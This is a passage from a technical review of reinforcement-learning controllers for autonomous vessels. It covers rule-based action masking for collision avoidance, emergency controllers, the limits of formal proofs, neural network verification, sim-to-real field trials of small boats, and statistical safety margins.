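In a give-way state, the supervisor simulates each candidate turn in segments of 40 seconds, assuming the target ship holds its course and speed. The first segment must change own ship's heading by at least 20°. The manoeuvre passes if no collision risk remains at the end and the ships have stayed safely apart throughout. Otherwise, the supervisor adds another segment, in which own ship either repeats the turn or sails straight on at the same or a higher speed. It stops adding segments when the manoeuvre reaches 200 seconds.

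Suppose own ship heads north at 5 m/s. A target ship of the same length is 2,940 m to the east and 2,100 m to the north, heading west at 7 m/s, so the two would meet in 420 seconds. In this example, there is a collision risk if the ships would pass within three ship lengths (525 m) of each other, even if own ship is up to 1 m/s faster or slower than planned. The distances below are for the least favourable of these speeds.

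| Candidate | Heading change | Predicted closest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any port turn | to port | not calculated | removed, wrong side |
| Straight on, at any acceleration | 0° | not calculated | removed, no turn |
| Slow starboard turn, 40 s | 14° | not calculated | removed, less than 20° |
| Medium starboard turn, 40 s | 28° | 425 m | needs another segment |
| Medium turn, then straight on for 40 s | 28° | 448 m | removed, too close |
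| Medium turn for 80 s | 55° | 1,079 m | permitted |
| Fast starboard turn, 40 s | 41° | 786 m | permitted |

(The paper prints the slow rate as 0.06 radians per second, which exceeds the ship's own limit of 0.03. The table assumes that 0.006 was meant.)

The policy may therefore choose the fast turn or the medium one. If it chooses the medium turn, it must keep turning for another 40 seconds. The supervisor also removes the options to speed up after the first segment, because they would bring own ship even closer to the target's bow.

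This leaves the policy few choices during an encounter. Afterwards, every action is available again, and the policy may turn the vessel back towards the ship it has just avoided. That could start a new encounter and force another large turn. Each turn would obey the formula, but the other ship's crew could find the sequence hard to interpret.

### The emergency controller

A stand-on ship that simply holds its course will collide if the other ship never gives way. To detect this, the supervisor uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach instead of predicting a single track. It assumes that the target ship can accelerate at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction and travel at up to 10 m/s. After 180 seconds, the target could be as much as

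½ × 0.045 × 180² = 729 m

from where constant course and speed would have taken it. If the area it could occupy at any moment in those 180 seconds overlaps own ship's predicted position, the emergency controller takes over.

The controller normally steers for a point behind the target ship's stern. This could increase the danger when the target is approaching from almost straight ahead, so own ship first turns 90° away. When the target is coming up from behind and a short acceleration would certainly be enough to avoid a collision, own ship speeds up without turning. The emergency ends when the target ship is behind own ship, moving away and more than 350 m distant.

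### Masking compared with penalties

Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of policy with PPO, using ten random seeds for each. The first had a penalty only for collisions, the second had penalties for collisions and rule violations, and the third trained with the supervisor. They constructed 2,000 dangerous encounters and kept 600 for testing. They also extracted 49 close encounters from AIS data recorded off the US coast in January 2019. Each cell in the table gives the result for constructed traffic first and recorded traffic second.

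| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | 86.8% / 83.1% | 3.13% / 0.41% | 2.65 / 0.75 |
| Rule penalty | 90.7% / 84.7% | 2.85% / 0.41% | 2.24 / 0.82 |
| No rule penalty, supervisor added after training | 44.0% / 78.3% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Rule penalty, supervisor added after training | 47.6% / 82.4% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Trained with the supervisor | 86.3% / 78.2% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |

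The violation count includes every time step in which a stand-on ship fails to hold its course, so one encounter can add several violations. The rule penalty reduced violations only slightly in constructed traffic and not at all in recorded traffic. Delay may be one reason penalties teach the rules poorly. With the reward that Müller and colleagues later used, the program cannot determine whether own ship obeyed the rules until some time after the manoeuvre was due to begin.

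The zeros for violations are expected, because the same formulas define both the permitted actions and the violations. They show that the software works as designed, but the collision results are more informative. Over ten seeds, the constructed tests comprise 6,000 runs per policy, with about 170 to 190 collisions without the supervisor and none with it. In recorded traffic, the 0.41% collision rate represents only two collisions in 490 runs, too few to show a difference. Zero collisions in 49 distinct encounters is also compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% in encounters of that kind.

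The emergency controller probably prevented many of the collisions. In the constructed encounters, the target ships hold nearly constant course and speed, so they do not give way when they should. For the policy trained with the supervisor, the emergency controller was in control for about 6% of the time steps.

Adding the supervisor only after training cut the number of goals reached in constructed traffic by roughly half. Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to situations that were rare or absent in training. A developer who plans to use a supervisor at sea should therefore train with it from the start.

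Cui and colleagues also found that masking worked better than reward terms. Their mask removes actions that would lead to a collision at the ships' current velocities. In the same simulator and with equal training, their policy learned faster and performed better by the end than policies that received the collision rules or a recommended safe heading only through the reward. But a mask based on collision courses alone can still allow a turn to the wrong side.

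### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the six states and the transitions between them implement the formalised rules. They then conclude that a policy restricted to the permitted actions always follows those rules. The proof assumes that:

- the ships are on the open sea, without fixed obstacles or traffic lanes;
- there is exactly one other ship, and both are power-driven;
- own ship moves exactly as the model predicts;
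- the sensors measure the target ship's state without error;
- no encounter is already under way at the start.

The check on a give-way manoeuvre assumes that the target ship holds its course and speed, and the emergency test assumes that it stays within the limits on speed and acceleration.

The proof does not establish that the ships will never collide. The regulations do not define which last-minute manoeuvre minimises the risk, so Krasowski and Althoff had no specification to verify the emergency controller against. They also tuned the time limits and angles by hand to make the rules satisfiable, and left for later work a proof that a permitted manoeuvre always exists. If every candidate turn fails, the ship needs a fallback. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a road-traffic system that switches to adaptive cruise control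 in the equivalent situation.

The vessel model makes the strong assumption that own ship reaches the commanded turning rate at once and always travels in the direction it points. A real 175 m ship that only just meets the IMO standards may travel 438 m before 10° of rudder has changed its heading by 10°. At 5 m/s this takes almost 90 seconds, whereas the modelled ship turns 28° or 41° in 40 seconds. More rudder would turn the real ship faster, but the supervisor could still approve a turn that the real ship completes too late.

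### A third vessel

Suppose the worked example included a third ship 300 m to starboard of own ship, on a parallel course at the same speed. The check covers only the crossing ship, so it would still permit the fast starboard turn. A minute after completing that turn, own ship would pass within about 97 m of the third ship, measured between the middles of their 175 m hulls. The ships could collide even though own ship had obeyed the rule for the crossing.

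Running a separate supervisor for each target ship would prevent this turn. But when one ship overtakes own ship while another crosses from starboard, the two masks would have no action in common.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts by ranking the duties. Avoiding a collision comes before the encounter rules, while some other duties may remain unranked. The program looks for a combination of tracks in which no ship could do better, by its own ranking, if it alone changed track. A ship may break a rule only if an equally defensible or more important duty forces it to, or if no available track satisfies the rule. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, every violation had one of these explanations.

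This is planning rather than reinforcement learning, but a supervisor could use a similar ranking to decide which actions to permit. The harder problem is that the ships have to exchange proposed tracks, which a conventional ship's crew would not do. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of ships, reaching 10,000 for four ships with ten possible tracks each.

### A current that the model lacks

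Suppose a current of 2 m/s carries own ship north, but the supervisor does not account for it. The target ship's measured velocity already includes the effect of the current. After the fast turn, the supervisor predicts a closest distance of at least 786 m, but the real distance would be about 340 m, below the required 525 m. With a current of 1 m/s, the real distance would be about 620 m, which is still enough.

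The supervisor may detect the remaining risk at a later check and order another turn. But the first manoeuvre did not resolve the encounter, though according to the proof it should have.

A proof about a model holds for a real ship only if the model's reachable states include every state the ship can reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that tests can confirm this only for the cases they cover. A developer can enlarge the model's disturbance limits to allow for stronger currents, but fewer manoeuvres will then pass the check.

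Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, based such limits on measurements. They ran about 100 trials with a model vessel in a laboratory basin and calculated the forces their ship equations did not explain. They then simulated 1,500 tracks with disturbances in the measured range and enclosed the tracks in a series of ellipsoids. Another 1,500 simulated tracks showed, with very high confidence, that at most 4.5% of tracks from the same distribution would leave the enclosure.

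The team used these sets to decide when a conventional path-following controller should turn to starboard. Two model ships had no collisions in 40 encounters, half of them in waves. A version that predicted only one track for the target ship had five collisions in 40 encounters, and a common method based on the time to the closest approach had one. The difference between zero and five is suggestive (p-value about 0.055), but the difference between zero and one could easily be due to chance.

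The prediction covered 2.5 seconds. By the usual scaling rules, this corresponds to about 21 seconds for a 175 m ship, far less than the 180 seconds in Krasowski and Althoff's emergency test.

### A stand-on vessel that turns

In the worked example, the target ship should hold its course. Suppose it instead turns 28° to port just as own ship completes the fast turn. The ships would then be on a collision course again and would meet in about 270 seconds. The supervisor would classify this as a new crossing and require another starboard turn. If the target ship turned much later, the emergency controller would have to take over. Own ship would still follow the formalised rules, but it would not be guaranteed to avoid the collision.

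The emergency test may also underestimate how sharply the target ship can turn. In normal operation, own ship may turn at the fast rate of 0.018 radians per second, which at 7 m/s gives a sideways acceleration of 7 × 0.018 = 0.126 m/s². This is almost three times the limit that the supervisor assumes for the target ship, so the limit is too low for traffic that includes ships as agile as own ship. A higher limit would make the test safer but trigger more emergencies.

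### Verifying the network itself

The proof for the masked controller does not depend on what the neural network has learned. Without a supervisor, a developer would have to prove that the network itself chooses safe commands.

Verification software might confirm, for example, that the network turns to starboard for every target ship between 10° and 100° off the starboard bow and 1 to 3 km away. But *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that such a result covers only a single instant. To show that the ship stays clear of the target, the software has to combine the network with a model of the ship and follow both over time.

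*Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this task by a set of starting states, a set of possible disturbances, a time step, a finite number of steps and the states that count as unsafe. Calculating the reachable states exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear system with a neural network, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The software therefore calculates a larger set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain them. The next step starts from this whole set, including states that the ship could never reach, so the overestimate can grow with each step.

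Suppose each step makes the box 2% wider than necessary, and the calculation has to cover a 420-second encounter.

| Time between commands | Steps | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 42 | 2.3 times |
| 3 s | 140 | 16 times |
| 0.5 s | 840 | about 17 million times |

The actual growth depends on the ship, the network and the method. Software can also calculate limits for many steps at once instead of one at a time. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this choice as a trade-off between tighter limits and less computation.

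This kind of proof has worked for two simplified aircraft systems, which *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified using reachability. A ship encounter takes longer, so the other ship has more time to do something unexpected. Under the 2024 limits on speed and acceleration, the target ship in the worked example could be about 3.9 km from its expected position after 420 seconds. The ships were only 3.6 km apart at the start, so a worst-case calculation for the whole encounter could hardly rule out a collision, however well the network steered.

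A proof over several minutes therefore needs an assumption about how the other ship behaves, such as that it holds its course or limits its turns. Network verification is more practical for narrower questions, such as whether a policy that has just avoided a ship would ever turn straight back towards it when the supervisor permits every action again.

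## From the simulator to real vessels

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated ships. Field trials of learned controllers have begun to measure the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the water. Most of these trials used boats that two people could carry.

### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Hull and thrusters | At 0.5 m/s, a boat had about half the drag that its nominal data implied |
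| Actuator delays and dead zones | A thruster took about 2 seconds to go from full astern to full ahead |
| Sensor errors | A camera system reported floating bottles a quarter of a second late |
| Disturbances | Wind and current moved an unpowered boat at up to 0.34 m/s |
| Other vessels | A crew may turn where a simulated target ship would hold its course |

If the simulator's drag is wrong, the boat moves faster or slower than in training, but the policy observes the speed and can correct it. A delay missing from the simulator is worse because the corrections also arrive late. Suppose a boat is turning at 20° per second and its thrusters take a second to stop pushing. The boat will turn at least another 20° after the policy orders the turn to end. A policy trained without this delay may then order a turn back and overshoot again, so that the boat swings from side to side.

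### Nominal and identified parameters

System identification means estimating a vessel's parameters from measurements of the real vessel. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Batista, Ro and colleagues (2024) did this for the Kingfisher, a 36 kg catamaran 1.35 m long with one thruster on each hull. Its task was to collect floating waste by passing within 0.3 m of a target up to 9 m away. The procedure had four steps:

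1. Hold the boat in place and measure the thrust at each command.
2. Accelerate from rest at a constant command until the speed settles. Drag then equals thrust, so repeating the test at several commands gives a curve of drag against speed.
3. Spin the boat on the spot to find its resistance to turning in the same way.
4. Drive circles and zig-zags to find its resistance to sideways motion.

The fourth step didn't produce a usable value for sideways resistance because the boat never slipped sideways faster than 0.1 m/s. The team instead set the resistance by hand to a high value that reproduced the observed behaviour. This is reasonable in calm water, but no measurement supports the value in a strong crosswind.

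The team fitted the forward drag with the formula au + bu², where u is the speed. The nominal values were a = 16.45 and b = 2.94, and the measurements gave a = 0 and b = 17.26.

| Speed | Drag, nominal parameters | Drag, identified parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 9.0 N | 4.3 N |
| 1.0 m/s | 19.4 N | 17.3 N |
| 1.5 m/s | 31.3 N | 38.8 N |

A policy trained with the nominal values therefore experiences a boat that slows down quickly at low speed, while the real one glides on.

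The team also used domain randomisation. Before each training episode, the program draws a set of simulator parameters ξ from chosen ranges, and training then looks for the policy that maximises

the average over ξ of E[R | ξ],

where R is the return. All four policies in the experiment trained with random variations in drag, sensor readings and outside forces. The comparison concerned two further choices: nominal or identified parameters, and 0 or 50% random variation in thruster force.

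The team tested each policy first in Gazebo, a second simulator that has its own physics code and uses the identified parameters, and then on the water. The table shows the published results averaged over targets at 3, 6 and 9 m. Effort is the sum of all thruster commands, which the team uses as a proxy for energy use.

| Parameters in training | Thruster variation | Time, simulated | Time, field | Effort, simulated | Effort, field |
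|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0% | 12.1 s | 7.7 s | 190 | 120 |
| Nominal | 50% | 5.3 s | 6.4 s | 83 | 105 |
| Identified | 0% | 5.1 s | 6.4 s | 81 | 96 |
| Identified | 50% | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 79 | 91 |

Either remedy alone shortened the field time by about 1.3 seconds, and both together shortened it by about 1.8 seconds. When thruster variation was already in use, adding identification reduced effort by 13.1% and time by 7.4%. But the gap narrowed only in effort, from 22 units to 13, and remained about 1.1 seconds in time.

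The first row shows that a simulator can also underestimate a policy's performance. In Gazebo, that policy missed the target and had to turn around, but it did much better on the real boat. The drag curves may partly explain this. They cross at about 1.15 m/s, close to the real boat's average speed on the longest runs, so the nominal drag was nearly right at that speed.

The field tests took place on one day with winds of no more than 6 km/h. The team describes the field data as limited and does not report how many runs it made, so a difference of half a second between two policies could be due to chance.

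### The boat that could not turn on the spot

A year later, part of the same group tested a new policy on the same boat. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans the next three seconds using a model of the boat. They tested both controllers in ordinary weather, then with a 4 kg weight on the right side and a net of half-filled bottles dragging behind.

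The team had no wind gauge and found weather forecasts unreliable for the test site, so they let the boat drift without power for eight minutes and recorded its motion. It reached 0.34 m/s forwards and 0.13 m/s sideways, compared with a top speed of 1.6 m/s under power. This is a simple way to describe the conditions of a trial, though it does not separate the effects of wind and current.

| Controller and condition | Seconds per metre | Effort per metre | Detour |
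|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, normal | 1.09 | 28.6 | 0.25 m |
| Learned, with weight and net | 1.25 | 36.2 | 0.16 m |
| Predictive, normal | 1.18 | 33.5 | 0.70 m |
| Predictive, with weight and net | 1.35 | 36.5 | 0.78 m |

The learned controller was faster and kept straighter in both conditions. Adding the weight and net raised its effort by 27% and the predictive controller's by 9%, which made their effort almost equal. The predictive controller was a modest baseline because its model treated drag as proportional to speed, while the 2024 measurements had found only a quadratic term in the forward direction. These results therefore don't show that learned control is better than a good conventional controller.

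The learned controller's one clear weakness was turning almost on the spot, which it had to do when a target was close by and well off to one side. It overshot these turns much more often on the water than in simulation, while the predictive controller turned slowly or reversed into position.

The cause could have been the drag, the boat's inertia or the thrusters, and the team could not tell which from the field data alone. The sound of the propellers suggested a delay. The team connected an oscilloscope to the boat's proprietary control board and found that the board limited how fast a command could change, so going from −1 to +1 took about two seconds.

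The policy had trained with up to 50% variation in thruster force, but this variation did not affect the timing of the thrust.

The trials also showed how easily a validated model goes out of date. When the propellers broke, the team printed replacements and had to measure the thrust curve again. The 2025 paper gives 5.83 for the boat's linear resistance to turning, although the 2024 measurements it cites list 0.83. One may be a misprint, but an assessor would have to find out which value the simulator used.

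### Paired runs with the delay included

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) added the measured limit to the simulator and tested the boat in stages:

1. Train the policy in a fast simulator that runs many boats in parallel.
2. Test it in Gazebo, where an independent physics program can expose a policy that has adapted to errors in the first simulator.
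3. Test it on the real boat with programmed targets, which the computer presents as if the camera had seen them.
4. Test it on the real boat with real bottles and the camera.

Because each stage changes only a few things, a new failure has few possible causes. In the third stage, for example, poor image recognition cannot cause a miss. For a larger vessel, the same approach would start in sheltered water without traffic, then introduce a cooperating vessel that follows an agreed track, and finally move to open water with ordinary traffic and an operator who can take over.

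Stages two and three used the same 15 targets under the same 14 conditions, which gave 210 simulated runs and 210 matching field runs. A run succeeded if the boat came within 15 cm of the target on its first pass. The table shows eight of the conditions, with average final distances.

| Condition | Successes, simulated | Successes, field | Final distance, simulated | Final distance, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
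| No added disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| Position data 0.1 s late | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Right thruster's command halved | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| 5.2 kg load, 20 cm off centre | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 cm | 5 cm |
| Target image shifted by up to 50 pixels | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| Same load and image error, thruster command cut by 30% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 cm | 7 cm |
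| Policy trained without the command limit | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 7 cm | 12 cm |
| Same policy, position data 0.1 s late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 cm | 15 cm |

The last two rows isolate the effect of training without the limit. The policy trained without it failed in 10 of 30 field runs, while the policy trained with it had no failures in the corresponding 30 runs. If all runs are independent, the p-value is about 0.0008. The boat also turned back and forth more under the policy trained without the limit. In undisturbed runs, it turned an average of 2.15 radians (123°) more than needed, compared with 0.18 radians (10°) under the other policy.

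Gazebo reproduced this failure because the team had put the measured limit into it. If both simulators had lacked the limit, the second would probably have confirmed the mistake. An independent simulator helps to find programming errors and numerical peculiarities, but it cannot replace missing measurements.

Across the 12 conditions with the better policy, 179 of 180 field runs succeeded, which puts the failure rate below about 2.6% for this mixture of conditions. The one failure occurred when the right thruster's command was halved. In reverse, that thruster could then push with only about 1 N, too little for a sharp right turn. The boat reached the target on a later pass, but a ship that fails to turn away from another vessel in time may not be able to try again.

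In the camera trials, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself over five missions, all on one day. An operator steered it to the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. The camera system took 0.25 seconds to process each image. The boat's pitching and errors in the image caused position errors of about 1 m at a range of 6 m, but less than 10 cm within 2 m.

Image errors mattered so little because the boat was heading for its target, so its estimate of the target's position improved as it got closer, when it needed to be precise. In collision avoidance, the vessel has to act while the other ship is still far away, when the position estimate is at its worst. The tolerance to camera errors therefore does not carry over to collision avoidance.

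### How wide the random ranges should be

The group changed its training ranges from study to study.

| Quantity varied in training | Batista and colleagues, 2024 | Batista and colleagues, 2025 | Batista and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster force | up to 50% | up to 50% | up to 10% |
| Drag | ±10% | ±10%, linear turning resistance ±100% | fixed |
| Centre of mass | fixed | up to 10 cm | up to 5 cm |
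| Outside force | offset up to 2.5 N, plus an oscillation of up to 2.5 N | up to 2.5 N | up to 0.3 N |
| Position and heading readings | ±3 cm, ±1.4° | ±3 cm, ±1.4° | ±3 cm, ±1.4° |

In 2026, after measuring the thrusters properly, the team used much narrower training ranges for thrust and outside forces. The policy still tolerated a 50% cut in one thruster's command, far outside its training range of 10%. A narrow range therefore does not necessarily produce a fragile policy, though it took the field test to show this.

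A training range is useful only if it includes the real vessel's value. Varying the nominal quadratic drag of 2.94 by 10% gives values from about 2.6 to 3.2, but the measured value was 17.26. The engineer should therefore measure first and then choose each range to cover the uncertainty that remains.

Very wide randomisation ranges also have a drawback. Suppose the same thruster command turns one simulated boat by 10° and another by 30°. A policy without memory receives the same observation for both boats, so it outputs a compromise that is too weak for one and too strong for the other. Sheltraw and colleagues warn that heavy randomisation tends to make policies overly cautious, and recommend reserving it for things that cannot be measured in advance, such as wind and waves.

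### Policies that infer the boat's dynamics

A policy with memory can avoid this compromise by observing how the boat responds to its commands. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for many different boats in three steps:

1. During the first phase, the policy receives nine numbers that describe the simulated boat: its peak acceleration and damping in surge, sway and yaw, and three coefficients for how these motions affect each other. A small network converts them into a code z.
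2. The team then freezes the policy and trains a second network, which sees only recent motion and commands, to produce an estimate ẑ of the same code. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖².
3. On a real boat, the policy uses ẑ, so nobody has to measure the nine numbers.

The team used two boats of 22 kg and 5 kg. Including added mass, full thrust accelerates the heavier one at about 0.9 m/s² and the lighter one at 3.3 m/s². After a single control cycle of 0.1 seconds from rest, their speeds would already differ by a factor of almost four, so recent commands and speeds reveal a lot about the boat. (The policy outputs a fraction of the maximum force, so an engineer still has to know each boat's maximum thrust.)

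In training, the delay varied between 0 and 0.2 seconds, currents reached 0.2 m/s, and wind and wave forces reached 10% of the available thrust. On the water, each boat had to track a rounded rectangle at 0.6 m/s, which was trajectory tracking rather than path following. The table shows average position errors.

| Controller | Simulation, ideal conditions | 22 kg boat | 5 kg boat |
|---|---|---|---|
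| Predictive controller, tuned for each boat | 0.33 cm | 4.6 cm | 4.1 cm |
| Policy trained for one boat | 0.65 cm | 5.5 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Adaptive policy | 0.84 cm | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| General policy without adaptation | 1.49 cm | 5.6 cm | 9.5 cm |

In simulation, the policy trained for one boat was more accurate than the adaptive policy, but on both real boats it was less accurate. Choosing a controller by simulated accuracy would therefore have selected the less accurate policy for the real boats. The simulated results cover five vessels without delay or disturbances, so the difference between the simulated and real results is not a paired measurement of the gap between simulation and reality.

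The adaptive policy and the predictive controller had practically equal position accuracy. The paper does not report the number of laps. The team calculated the errors from the same satellite and motion sensors that the controllers used, so a constant sensor error would not appear in the results. Both boats could also push themselves sideways, which most ships under way cannot do.

Adaptation creates a new testing problem because the same observation can now lead to different commands, depending on the previous few seconds. When the team suddenly reduced a boat's inertia and damping in a simplified simulation, the estimate took about a second to settle, and the policy used an outdated estimate until then. Tests should therefore include sudden changes, such as a load shifting or a thruster failing during an avoidance turn. Readings from a faulty speed sensor might also look like a change in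 drag, and the policy could then adapt even though the drag has not changed.

### Fitting the simulator to one boat

Sheltraw and colleagues instead matched the simulator closely to a single boat. They first estimated the boat's drag and thruster parameters from short manoeuvres using the equations of motion, and took the added mass from a computer model of the hull.

They then replayed the recorded thruster commands in 256 parallel simulations and used CMA-ES, the optimiser that Müller and colleagues used for falsification, to adjust the parameters until the simulated tracks resembled the recorded ones. They fitted one manoeuvre at a time, using the forward run for forward drag and the loss of thrust at speed, the reverse run for efficiency in reverse, the turn for inertia and resistance in yaw, and the zig-zag for sideways resistance. They fixed the values after each step so that fitting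 a later manoeuvre could not mask an error by changing them.

The second fit is useful because the simulator is itself approximate, so physically correct parameters may not give the most realistic motion. In a river with varying currents, a policy trained in the fitted simulator held the boat's position with a root-mean-square error of 0.39 m, compared with 1.07 m for a policy trained with the first estimates. The average heading error fell from 17.3° to 10.4°. Even the smaller position error is more than a third of the boat's length.

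A simulator fitted in this way may reproduce the recorded tracks even if its parameters are wrong. For example, too much drag can compensate for too much thrust in the recorded manoeuvres, but the simulated and real tracks will then diverge in others. The path-following tests described earlier, in which the policy from the zig-zag fit missed a turn, are consistent with this.

### A 17-ton boat among real ships

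Cui and colleagues ran the only one of these trials that involved collision avoidance and real traffic. Their 17-ton jet-driven boat travelled at 10 knots. Once a second, the policy chose one of 18 headings, and a conventional controller converted the heading into throttle and steering commands. This division probably reduces the gap between simulator and vessel, since the policy does not control the thrusters directly. The policy also had a memory of recent observations, and it was trained with random variations in current, sensor readings and command transmission.

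In simulation, the reinforcement-learning controller reached the goal in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% of runs into a port. A conventional planner that rules out velocities leading to a collision reached it in 70% and 67% of runs, respectively. The team did not test this planner on the real boat.

For the sea trials, the team used the coastline and fixed obstacles from the simulator's map, so the breakwater existed only in the boat's computer. The boat tracked real ships through their AIS reports, and a qualified operator stayed on board. This setup is a sensible intermediate stage because hitting a virtual breakwater does no damage, but it does not test whether radar would detect a real breakwater or how the water near one would affect the boat.

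The full policy reached its destinations without a collision. A version trained without random variations swung back and forth along its route, and a version without memory steered erratically and collided, presumably with virtual obstacles. These comparisons suggest that both features matter, but the results are given only as plotted tracks, without the number of runs or the distances to the real ships. Counting each of the two scenarios as one success gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The trial shows that a learned controller can steer a boat of this size at sea, but not how often it would fail.

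### What the trials have in common

| Study | Vessel | Task on the water | Real moving ships | Compared on the water with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and colleagues, 2024 | 36 kg | Reaching a target | No | Other learned policies |
| Batista and colleagues, 2025 | 36 kg | Reaching a target | No | Predictive controller |
| Batista and colleagues, 2026 | 36 kg | Reaching a target | No | Policy trained without the command limit |
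| Cui and colleagues | 17 tons | Collision avoidance | Yes, through AIS | Two reduced versions of the policy |
| Jiang and colleagues | 22 kg and 5 kg | Trajectory tracking | No | Predictive controller and other policies |
| Sheltraw and colleagues | 1.05 m long | Path following and holding position | No | Policies from other simulator fits |

Only the last study tested path following in the strict sense, and it did so without traffic. None of the six studies measured compliance with the collision regulations on the water. The conduct of other vessels, the last source of the gap, has therefore hardly been tested with learned controllers. Paine and colleagues came closer by including a crewed boat in their trials, but they tested a filter combined with rule-based steering.

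The two comparisons with conventional controllers show how the weather alone affects accuracy. When the tuned predictive controller also misses by 4 cm, a similar error in the learned controller is not a sign of bad training.

### Why a small boat does not stand in for a cargo ship

Ships make waves, and gravity governs how those waves move. For a model to make waves of the same shape as the full-sized ship, both need the same Froude number,

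Fr = U / √(gL),

where U is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length. If the ship is k times as long as the model, it has to travel √k times as fast. Time is distance divided by speed, so every manoeuvre takes k/√k = √k times as long. For a 1:70 model such as CyberShip II, √70 is about 8.4, and the model completes each manoeuvre 8.4 times faster than the ship would.

| Quantity | 1:70 model | Corresponding value for the ship |
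|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.255 m | 88 m |
| Mass | 23.8 kg | about 8,200 tons |
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| Time for a manoeuvre | 10 s | 84 s |
| Delay | 0.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Wind | 2 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Wave height | 5 cm | 3.5 m |

In some respects, the test is harder for small boats. The strongest wind during the 2024 trials, 6 km/h, would correspond to a gale of 19 m/s for a 175 m ship.

In principle, an engineer could convert a scale model's policy for the ship by rescaling its inputs and outputs, but the conversion would not be exact. Friction with the water scales differently and is relatively stronger on the model, so the model loses speed sooner when the propeller stops. A stopping distance measured on the model and converted to ship lengths is therefore too short, which is more dangerous than one that is too long. Delays in the engines, steering gear and sensors also do not scale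 with the square root of length.

The boats in these trials also steer and slow down differently from cargo ships. The Kingfisher turns by running one thruster forwards and the other in reverse, while a typical cargo ship uses a rudder, which needs water flowing past it. With its thrust off, Jiang and colleagues' 22 kg boat loses 63% of its speed in about 0.8 seconds, while a 1,050 kg passenger boat that they only simulated takes about 9 seconds. A large ship takes minutes, so its controller needs a longer memory. A network with only a few seconds of memory would learn little about how the ship moves.

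Even a 17-ton boat can turn or stop within a short distance when it reacts late, whereas a ship cannot. If a controller steers such a boat clear of a full-sized tanker, that does not show it would be safe on a ship, because the same late turn by another tanker could end in a collision.

The same staged tests, drift measurement and search for hidden delays would work on a ship of any size, but each ship needs its own measurements.

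### A safety margin from paired runs

If a team repeats each field run in the simulator, it can measure how much closer to danger the real vessel comes. Batista and colleagues define the gap for any measure Ψ, such as time or final distance, as

G = (1/n) × the sum of |Ψ_sim − Ψ_field| over all n pairs.

Their published gaps, however, equal the differences between the average simulated and average field results, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the simulated distances are 3 m and 3 m and the field distances are 1 m and 5 m, the formula gives a gap of 2 m, but the difference between the averages is zero.

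Even the correct average is unsuitable as a safety margin. With the right thruster's command halved, the average final distance was 3 cm in simulation and 8 cm on the water, both well within the 15 cm tolerance, but one of the 15 field runs did not meet it.

A safety margin should be based on the worst pairs instead, and only on errors in the dangerous direction. Let d be the closest distance to another ship in a run. The shortfall of a pair is

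e = d_sim − d_field,

which is positive if the real vessel came closer than the simulated one. Take the largest shortfall in n independent pairs as the margin m. With 95% confidence, the share of future runs whose shortfall exceeds m is then at most

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the same formula as for n tests without a failure.

| Paired runs | Share of future runs that may exceed the margin |
|---|---|
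| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 210 | 1.4% |

The real vessel can come closer than a required distance D only if the simulated distance was below D + m or the shortfall was larger than m. Therefore

Pr(d_field < D) ≤ Pr(d_sim < D + m) + q.

Suppose a boat has to stay 20 m from other vessels, and the largest shortfall in 59 paired encounters is 8 m. The team then has to require 28 m in the simulator. If random testing shows that the simulated boat comes closer than 28 m in at most 0.1% of encounters, the bound for the real boat is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. (Each part holds with 95% confidence, so the sum holds with at least 90%.)

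Almost all of this bound comes from the small number of field runs. Millions of additional simulations would reduce only the 0.1%. To claim a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 by this method, the team would need about 30,000 paired encounters on the water, which is hardly feasible. It could instead assume that the shortfalls follow a known distribution and calculate a larger margin that they would rarely exceed. But 59 runs provide little evidence about such rare events, so the claim would depend mainly on that assumption.

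The pairs also have to resemble the conditions and equipment with which the vessel will later operate. A margin measured in light wind does not apply in a gale, and fitting a new propeller requires new pairs.

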